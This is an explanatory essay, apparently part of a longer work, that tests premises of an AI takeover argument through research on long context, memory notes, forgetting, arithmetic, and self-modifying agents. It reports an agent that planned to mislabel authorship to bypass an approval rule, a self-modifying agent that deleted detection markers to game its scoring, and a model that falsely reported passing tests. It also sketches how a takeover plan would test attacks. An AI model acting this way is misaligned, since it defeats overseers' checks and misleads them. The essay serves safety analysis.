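Early tests of long contexts hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text (the "haystack") and asked about it. Models could often pass by matching words in the question to the same words in the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that shortcut. In one example, the needle is a sentence saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model is asked which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the needle and the question share no useful words. Of the 13 models tested, 11 scored less than half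 as high at 32,000 tokens as they had on short texts.

Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to attention, which works less well when no words match. In the example above, if the right token led by 5 points instead of 10, it would get just 13% of the attention, even with only 1,000 other tokens.

Models have improved a lot since then. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), leading models score near the maximum on RULER, for years the standard long-context test, but not on OOLONG. In OOLONG, models must work through many small classification problems and then answer questions about the totals. No single passage contains the answer, so a model that skips a few items will get the total wrong.

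Two other tests show the same difference between finding and combining. In the eight-needle test, the model receives a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem about the same animal, and must reproduce the reply to one of them. GraphWalks fills the context with links between meaningless codes. In its "parents" version, the model searches for and lists every code that links to a given one. In its "breadth-first" version, the model starts from one code and lists all the codes a certain number of steps away, so each step depends on the one before. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, all published in 2026. Google uses its own version of the eight-needle test, so its row is not strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

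| Model | Test | Score on shorter texts | Score on the longest texts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Eight needles | 91.8% (up to 128,000 tokens) | 54.0% (1 million) | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Eight needles | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Eight needles | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | GraphWalks, parents | 90.1 (256,000) | 58.5 (1 million) | Anthropic |
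| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parents | 99.96 (256,000) | 97.5 (1 million) | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 73.7 (256,000) | 45.4 (1 million) | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) | Anthropic |

GPT-6 Astra nearly solves the eight-needle test, which its predecessor failed about a quarter of the time at the longest lengths. When the input grows from 256,000 to a million tokens, Mythos 5's score drops about 2 points on the search task and about 12 on the task that requires chaining steps together.

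The broadest comparison is an older one from May 2026, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on eight kinds of task at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's overall score for the whole range was 24.3% lower than its score for lengths up to 128,000. The loss ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning. It also varied by task within a single model. Over the full range, GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in its context, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. Some of the average loss is unrelated to attention, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text too long for a model's context window.

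Language models can have trouble even with short texts. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, used evidence near the middle of the context least, at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found that most models became much less accurate once a deduction took more than ten steps, although the text filled only a small part of their context windows.

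Performance seems to decline less in practical work than in these puzzles. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program's source code from the compiled program and its documentation. Anthropic reports that the programs Claude Fable 5.1 rebuilt passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in runs that sometimes filled the whole million-token window. One likely reason is that a coding agent can reopen a file instead of relying on what it read 800,000 tokens ago.

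When text fits in the context window, the best models of 2026 almost always find the right information in it, but they are noticeably less accurate at combining what they find. Their memory for this text is imperfect but still much better than a person's. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or eight or nine novels, and nobody could read that much once and then recite the third of eight similar poems from it.

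### Notes the agent has to remember to read

The context disappears when the session ends, and a long job can fill it well before that. Agents therefore keep files, which store text exactly until someone deletes them. Recall is still a problem, much as in Good's account of the machines of the 1960s, because the agent has to decide what to write down and later think to look for it.

Anthropic's system card describes a case in which Mythos 5 did not check its memory files before acting. A user asked the model to improve the design of a website. The model built its own screenshot tool, which risked taking control of the user's browser during a video meeting. Its memory files already named the user's preferred tool, which did the job in a single run once the model found the note. Anthropic also lists as a recurring pattern that the model repeated mistakes even though its notes contained a correction.

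Such failures are not very common. Among 886 everyday uses, Anthropic counted four in which the model clearly ignored an instruction, a format rule or a required step. The true number may be higher, since Anthropic looked only for unambiguous problems.

Notes can also preserve a bad lesson. In another case from the same system card, Anthropic's rules required two people to approve code written by an agent but only one to approve code written by a person. Mythos 5 had earlier saved a note to itself to always list the human as the author. It followed the note, but a permission check stopped it. The case is worrying for control but also partly reassuring, because the plan was in a plain-text file that people could open, correct or delete, which they cannot do with a lesson spread over billions of weights.

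Notes help a good deal when they work. Anthropic let two models play the card game *Slay the Spire* with files that persisted between games. The files improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as that of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Using notes well is evidently a skill that improves along with a model's other skills.

### What summaries lose

An agent that runs out of room in its context window during a task usually relies on compaction, in which a language model summarizes the work so far and the software replaces the history with that summary so the agent can continue. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that compaction is now routine and that agent systems often start it well before the window is full, because quality declines as the context grows. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) specifies that the agent keeps its full history as long as the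 history plus the latest step fits the budget. Otherwise, the summary becomes the agent's only record of the past. The next summary will be partly a summary of this one, so any detail omitted here will be missing from all later summaries.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compressing an agent's history hurts its performance. They collected 200 tasks in web research, coding and office work that an agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, limited to the number of actions the successful run had taken from that point. It finished the task 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

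The losses depended on where the agent's progress was stored. The researchers also ran the coding tasks without a summary, once with the agent's edited files in place and once with the original files.

| Point of interruption | Research, summary | Coding, summary and edited files | Coding, edited files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
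| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in the files it has edited, and compaction doesn't change these. When the agent was interrupted three quarters of the way through, the edited files alone were enough to finish 71.9% of the tasks, and adding a summary raised this by about 14 percentage points. By contrast, a web research agent's evidence exists only in its history, so a later interruption leaves more for the summary to preserve. These agents failed more often the later they were interrupted.

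Chen and colleagues found that summaries fail in two main ways. If a summary omits something, the agent repeats old work until it runs out of actions. If it distorts something, for example by presenting a guess as an established fact, the agent tends to stop early with the wrong answer. Distortion seems more dangerous on a long job, since the agent has no reason to check what is recorded as fact.

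These figures probably exaggerate the loss in everyday use. The limit on actions left agents no time to look anything up again, and cutting the history to a tenth is drastic when the average coding run was only 8,800 tokens long. Some failures were due to chance, since a task that the agent solves 80% of the time has about an even chance of being solved three times in a row. Agents do much better with more room to recover. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 up to 10 million tokens per question on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches from which Chen and colleagues also took their research tasks, and started compaction at 200,000. The model scored 88%, even though any run that passed a million tokens would have gone through several summaries. But CompAct-Bench has only one compaction per task, so it doesn't test the effect of the many compactions an agent would go through over weeks of work.

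Developers are working on the problem in several ways. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents to write better summaries as part of their training on long tasks, and leaves the most recent steps unsummarized. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tries to reduce distortion by checking whether each entry in a summary comes from something the agent observed or from its earlier memory, and deleting unsupported reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a system in which the agent keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows, so it can still find a test result that it left out of its notes. This comes close to perfect retention of everything the agent has read during the task, but the agent will search for an old result only if it suspects that the result matters.

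Outside memory stores information exactly, but retrieving it can go wrong. An agent with good notes and a searchable history can follow a plan for longer than its context window alone would allow, but it may repeat work, miss a note or trust a bad summary. People who work from notes have the same problems, although they also remember some of the job without their notes.

### Why new training can erase old knowledge

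Notes and context don't change the network. To learn from experience the way a person does, a model would have to update its weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by that input's own weight and adds the results.

- Task A: for the inputs 1 and 1, the output should be 2. Starting from zero, training moves both weights equally and stops at 1 and 1. The output is 2, as it should be.
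- Task B: for the inputs 1 and 0, the output should be 3. The second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the error and training leaves it alone. The first weight rises from 1 to 3.

The network now gets task B right, but on task A it wrongly gives 3 + 1 = 4. The same network could solve both tasks with the weights 3 and −1, but training on B alone contains no information about A. If the training had mixed examples of both tasks, the network would have found those weights.

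Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one. They also simulated a classic memory experiment in which people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that pairs the same cue words with new words. People forget a good part of the first list, but the network forgot practically all of it.

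The obvious remedy is to keep mixing in old material, but that means keeping the old data and training on it again and again. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another remedy in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to it. Training on task B then minimizes:

error on B + (λ/2) × the sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

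The method penalizes changes to weights that are important for task A, but lets weights that matter little change freely. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. With this method, a single network learned Atari games one after another and kept much of its skill at the earlier ones, though it did not play as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

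Some kinds of training seem to cause less forgetting from the start. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared two ways of teaching a trained model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Both methods taught the new task about equally well, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

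The researchers argue that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's probabilities on the new task. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the network could answer a picture of an even digit with any even digit and be right. Supervised training on arbitrary labels, such as "0" for every even digit, forces a large shift. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens whichever correct answers the network was already likely to give, so it shifts the probabilities less. When the researchers designed supervised labels to stay as close as possible to the network's original behaviour, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

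This helps more with teaching skills than with teaching facts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes produces it, and a model won't guess by chance who holds the key to a particular server room.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means training a model on one thing after another without losing what it learned before. In 2026, developers of the leading agents mostly work around this problem by having the agent write down what it learns. A typical example is ACE, a 2026 method described in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, in which the agent builds a written playbook from feedback on its work while the model's weights stay unchanged.

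A company adds new knowledge to the weights by training a new version on data it chooses, which often excludes an agent's own experience. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, it announced that it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety purposes and would not train new Claude models on it. If an agent spent those 30 days learning how a customer's warehouse works, the next model would have none of that knowledge except what the customer had kept in files.

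People also forget names, dates and most of what they read, and they would do far worse than a language model on any test of exact recall from a long text. But a new employee who forgets most of the training manual still gets better at the job over the months, usually without losing earlier skills. Some of what the employee learns is hard to put into words, such as a sense of which alarms are false or which colleague's estimates are too optimistic. An agent can write down part of this knowledge, but it has to reread the notes in every session, and they take up room in its context.

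So people have the advantage in lasting learning from experience, and even the comparative premise fails here. How much this matters to a takeover argument depends on the plan. An agent that starts with expert knowledge of law and programming may need to learn little on the job, and may be able to keep what it does learn in a folder of notes. A plan that depends on getting steadily better at dealing with one institution over several years would be much harder for an agent whose weights never change.

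## Exact computation and long chains of steps

The second premise, exact computation, is probably appealing largely because calculators and spreadsheets almost never get a sum wrong. A language model runs on similar chips, but they do arithmetic on its weights, not on the numbers in the question. When a user asks for 36 + 59, no instruction in the program adds 36 to 59. The network has to produce "95" by a procedure it learned in training, which may be only approximately right.

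### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this procedure inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable substitute for the network out of "features", each of which responds to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested such findings by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

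The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, so a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

This works as long as the rough estimate is close enough. An estimate of 88 would presumably have led to 85, the same error as forgetting to carry the one.

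The same lookup is active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" feature for a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

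When asked how it had got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the researchers had found no such steps. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from texts that people wrote, but learned to do addition as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in training forced the two to agree. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the model had to find the cosine of a large number. It claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers could find no trace of a calculation. A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence that its method was correct.

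### Carries and long multiplication

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a test in which models added pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits. Most models already made some errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew. Mistakes in carrying or in lining up the digits made up 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 63% of GPT-5's.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes a theory of why carrying goes wrong that Wen and colleagues proposed earlier the same year. To get a digit right, the network must determine whether the columns to its right produce a carry. In 2,499 + 3,500, the last three columns each add up to 9, so together they contribute 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999 of a carry to the thousands. That is just short of 1, so there is no carry and the answer is 5,999. If the network holds this quantity as a slightly noisy number, 0.999 can come out as 1.001,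 and the answer becomes 6,999. An ordinary adding circuit never has this problem, because it handles carries as whole numbers, starting from the right.

Multiplication has more carries and more partial results to combine than addition. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and a planning-like optimization problem. They also derived mathematically how errors accumulate when a model applies a slightly wrong procedure repeatedly, either in parallel or in sequence.

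Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all language models. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 80,800 problems multiplying two four-digit numbers. After standard training, the network got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete products. It had learned the digits at both ends of the product but not those in the middle.

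The middle digits are harder because they depend on more of the input. The last digit of the product depends on one pair of digits, while the fourth digit from the right depends on four pairs plus any carry from the columns to its right. Standard training rewards each correct digit but doesn't provide these intermediate sums, and the network reached a state where small adjustments no longer helped. A network with six times as many layers got stuck in the same way.

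Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In one, the examples at first included written working, which the researchers gradually removed until the network had to give the answer directly. It then solved all 1,000 test problems. In the other, the network also had to predict the running sum behind each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. So a small transformer can multiply, although ordinary training may not teach it how. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a single line of digits. With a two-dimensional layout, more like long multiplication on squared paper, a network with 321 parameters was enough to multiply.

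Even a perfect test score doesn't show that a large language model can multiply every pair of four-digit numbers correctly. There are 81 million such pairs, and 1,000 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. A programmer can prove that a multiplication routine works for every input, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model by inspecting its weights.

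### Mental arithmetic in 2026

Large models have become much better at exact computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers and 1,000 calculations with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer immediately, without tools or written working.

| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Five to seven nested operations |
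|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

The researchers warn against reading these scores as a ranking, since they could not control how each company ran its model, but the differences are large. GPT-5.5 is almost perfect at both tasks, while GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, failed two thirds of the multiplications. Qwen3.5-397B multiplies as well as GPT-5.5 but fails four out of five of the nested problems, so skill at one kind of calculation is evidently a poor guide to skill at another.

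Like people, language models calculate much more accurately when they write out their working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared GPT-5 at its highest and lowest reasoning settings, which control how much working the model writes before it answers. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication at the highest setting and 14.2% at the lowest. On standard deviations, which take many more operations, it scored only 34.4% even at the highest setting.

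When a model gets a multiplication wrong, the answer can look convincing. Bolton and colleagues tested several small models on 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Someone checking such an answer by rounding the numbers and multiplying in their head would probably accept it.

The best models are much better than humans at mental arithmetic, since few people could multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads even once. But the models are still worse than a cheap calculator, and exact computation requires them to match it.

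### Why the same question can get different answers

A calculator also gives the same answer every time, but a language model usually does not, because the software picks at random among the likely tokens. Users can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

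Rounding is part of the cause. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears too. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result slightly.

The order of the additions changes because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches to keep the chip busy. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests can change the last digits of a user's calculation. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

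The company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, though the company had not fully optimized the software.

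Repeatability would help an investigator replay what an agent did before an accident. It does not make the agent more accurate, since a repeatable model that gets a multiplication wrong will get it wrong every time.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent with a 1% error rate per step is likely to fail a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

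| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. People often cite the same formula as a reason why language models will never manage long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, an agent that is right 99% of the time manages 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time manages 693. This tenfold increase comes from an improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps.

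The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it got one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total.

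Most models did the first turn almost perfectly. But without written working, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in the first experiment, lost the correct total within 15 turns more than half the time. Its error rate also rose as the task went on, whereas people tend to get better at a repetitive job with practice.

The researchers suspected that earlier mistakes were causing later ones, so they replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones, some right and some wrong. The more of these were wrong, the worse the model did at turn 100. This is to be expected of a network trained to continue text in the same style, because text full of wrong sums most plausibly continues with another wrong sum. Larger models showed the effect too. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

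Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and their successors are probably better.

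Practical tasks are harder than this one in some ways and easier in others. Their steps are harder, and an agent may keep building on an early misjudgment. When the researchers reviewed records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks, they judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled the effect they had found. But many mistakes in practical work are easy to notice and undo. If an agent errs in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

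Telling a model to check itself does not reliably catch errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recalculate the whole total at every turn. This helped some models at first, but the recalculations filled the context window, and some models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Voting on every step

Another remedy is to do each step several times and take the majority answer. Suppose three independent attempts each have a 1% chance of error. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of them are:

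3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. For 1,000 steps, it rises from almost nothing to 74%. This takes three times as much computation.

The agents have to vote at every step. If three agents work through all 100 steps alone, each has a 37% chance of reaching the right result, and the chance that at least two of them do is only about 30%. Voting favors the answer that agents already give most often, so it helps only where that answer is right.

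*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed with more.

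The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. It threw out any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's error rate rose to about 10% when its answers ran long.

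If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance of completing all s steps is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ˢ

For short answers, the model was wrong about once in 1,000 times. At that error rate, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting through the million moves, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The researchers chose three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. For a task a million times longer, a lead of five votes would again give a 99.9% chance of success.

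Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely helped on their task of adding up numbers. The results probably differ because all the attempts at a given turn of the addition task shared the same history, including its mistakes, so they were likely to go wrong together, whereas each of Meyerson's agents started with a clean context and an easy question. Copies of one model also tend to share errors, which makes voting among them less effective. Even in the Hanoi experiment, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

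The experiment shows that a system made of fallible parts can execute a very long plan without an error. It doesn't show that the system could have found the plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, each with one correct answer that the model usually got right. They acknowledge that it is an open question which important tasks can be divided this way. There is no agreed list of steps for winning over a hostile committee, for example, and three agents that agree on the next step may all be wrong.

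### Exactness from code and proof checkers

A programmer would solve the Towers of Hanoi with a few lines of code and get all the moves in about a second, and an agent with tools can do the same. In the addition test in *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code was the only system whose accuracy did not drop markedly as the numbers got longer. It usually wrote a short Python script and reported the result. The network then has to get only the script right, and the script is as short for 100-digit numbers as for five-digit ones.

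Proof checkers extend this from calculation to reasoning. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a checker such as Lean rejects it if any step does not follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. The checker is an ordinary program, and the part that has to be trustworthy is small enough for experts to examine closely.

With a checker, an agent only needs to be right occasionally, while voting requires it to be usually right. If a model finds a valid proof in only one of 1,000 attempts, then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. In practice models do better than blind repetition, because the checker reports which step failed and the model can repair it. Failed attempts still take time and money, but the checker keeps their errors out of the finished proof.

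The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence of how much networks can do despite making arithmetic errors. Bolton and colleagues note that such networks have helped resolve some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work they cite on Erdős's conjectures used formal proof search, in which AI systems look for proofs that a checker will accept. Because the checker rejects invalid steps, a network that might get a long multiplication wrong can still produce a long, difficult proof in which every step is valid.

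So the strict version of the premise is false for a network without tools, but close to true for an agent with tools if someone can state the problem formally and a program can check the answer. People can use the same checkers, but an agent can submit thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write one.

### What a checker cannot settle

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem about debts that doesn't mean what they intended, and the checker will still accept a valid proof of it. Software tests have a similar weakness, because they show only that a program works in the cases somebody thought to test.

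Goals are even harder to state formally. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its delivery costs. A program can calculate the cheapest set of routes, and a checker could confirm that no cheaper set exists, but neither would establish whether the company is willing to make customers in remote villages wait an extra week for their parcels. The agent has to judge that from the request and what it knows about the company, using only the bare network. Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to a tool.

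The parts of a takeover plan would therefore vary greatly in reliability. An agent can often check for itself whether a method of breaking into a computer works. If it has a copy of the target's software, it can test an attack privately as many times as it likes and use only a version that works. It has no such copy of a security guard, a supplier or a government, so it can test a lie on them only by telling it. They may then discover a mistake at the same moment as the agent does.

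## An agent changing its own weights or software

An agent that keeps making the same mistake could in principle remove the cause by changing its own weights or the software around them. The third premise assumes that an agent can do this self-upgrading quickly and without losing existing abilities. The agent would need permission, knowledge of which change would help, and a way to check whether it worked.

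An agent with permission to change its own weights or software may not know which changes to make. A new employee with the password to a bank's computers can edit any line of its software without knowing which line makes the transfers slow. Whether an agent has permission depends mostly on where the files are. The weights of a commercial model are stored on its developer's servers, normally out of reach of an agent that works on a customer's laptop, though the agent can often edit its own notes and tools. An agent that runs on downloaded weights could overwrite them like any other file.

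Sotala described two ways for a digital mind to find good changes. It could understand its own architecture well enough to identify sensible changes, or it could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one differently, test them at length and delete those that had not improved. Trial and error requires little understanding, but it needs good tests, and a test can miss damage that appears only later.

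### Rewriting the software around the model

The easiest part of an agent to change is the code around the network, such as its prompts, its tools and the rules for when to try again. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, because in practice nobody can prove, for example, that an extra search tool will make a language model better at programming.

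The system starts with a simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a programming test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tries the new version on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and archives the new version if it can still edit code.

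After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first version. A separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features resembled those a human programmer might add. One let the agent replace a few words in a file without overwriting the whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and pick the best solution.

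Letting the modified agents make further changes to themselves seems to have helped. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off. They also tried building only on the latest version, without the archive, but then one bad change made later progress harder. Even the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents, so the agents evidently could not predict which changes would help.

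The weights never changed. The finished software also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the tasks with it, compared with 19% with the original software. Better software can evidently improve a model's performance greatly, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit what the system can achieve.

One run took about two weeks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares this system with a similar one and estimates that a full run of either on SWE-bench costs about $13,000, mostly for testing the new versions. Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but it used a newer model, so its software does not account for all of the improvement. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools during a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*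 (2026).

Trial and error goes wrong when a change raises the score without improving the agent. With very long contexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, and reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to fix this. The software put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and the scoring program counted the agent as faking if the same markers appeared in the model's own text. One version still faked tool use but got a perfect score, because it had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the scoring program could no longer detect the faking. Sotala had described a similar danger called wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals.

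The agents gamed the scoring this way even when the researchers hid the scoring code, and did so more often when the code was visible. Hiding a test evidently doesn't prevent this if an agent can alter the evidence the test relies on.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Weights are harder to change usefully than code because they have no labels. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for finding and rewriting a single fact.

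Causal tracing is a way to find which parts of a model matter for recalling a fact. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researchers first add noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original numbers at one layer and one token at a time. If this brings back "Paris", that layer and token matter for recalling the fact. The researchers found that the places that mattered were mainly in certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

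Each of these layers contains a large grid of weights, or matrix, W. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats the matrix as a memory that takes in a key and returns a value. Here the key is a list of numbers that stands for the Eiffel Tower, and the value carries what the model has learned about it. To move the tower to Rome, the method searches for a new value v* that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes W so that the tower's key, k*, produces v*. The simplest such change is:

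Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

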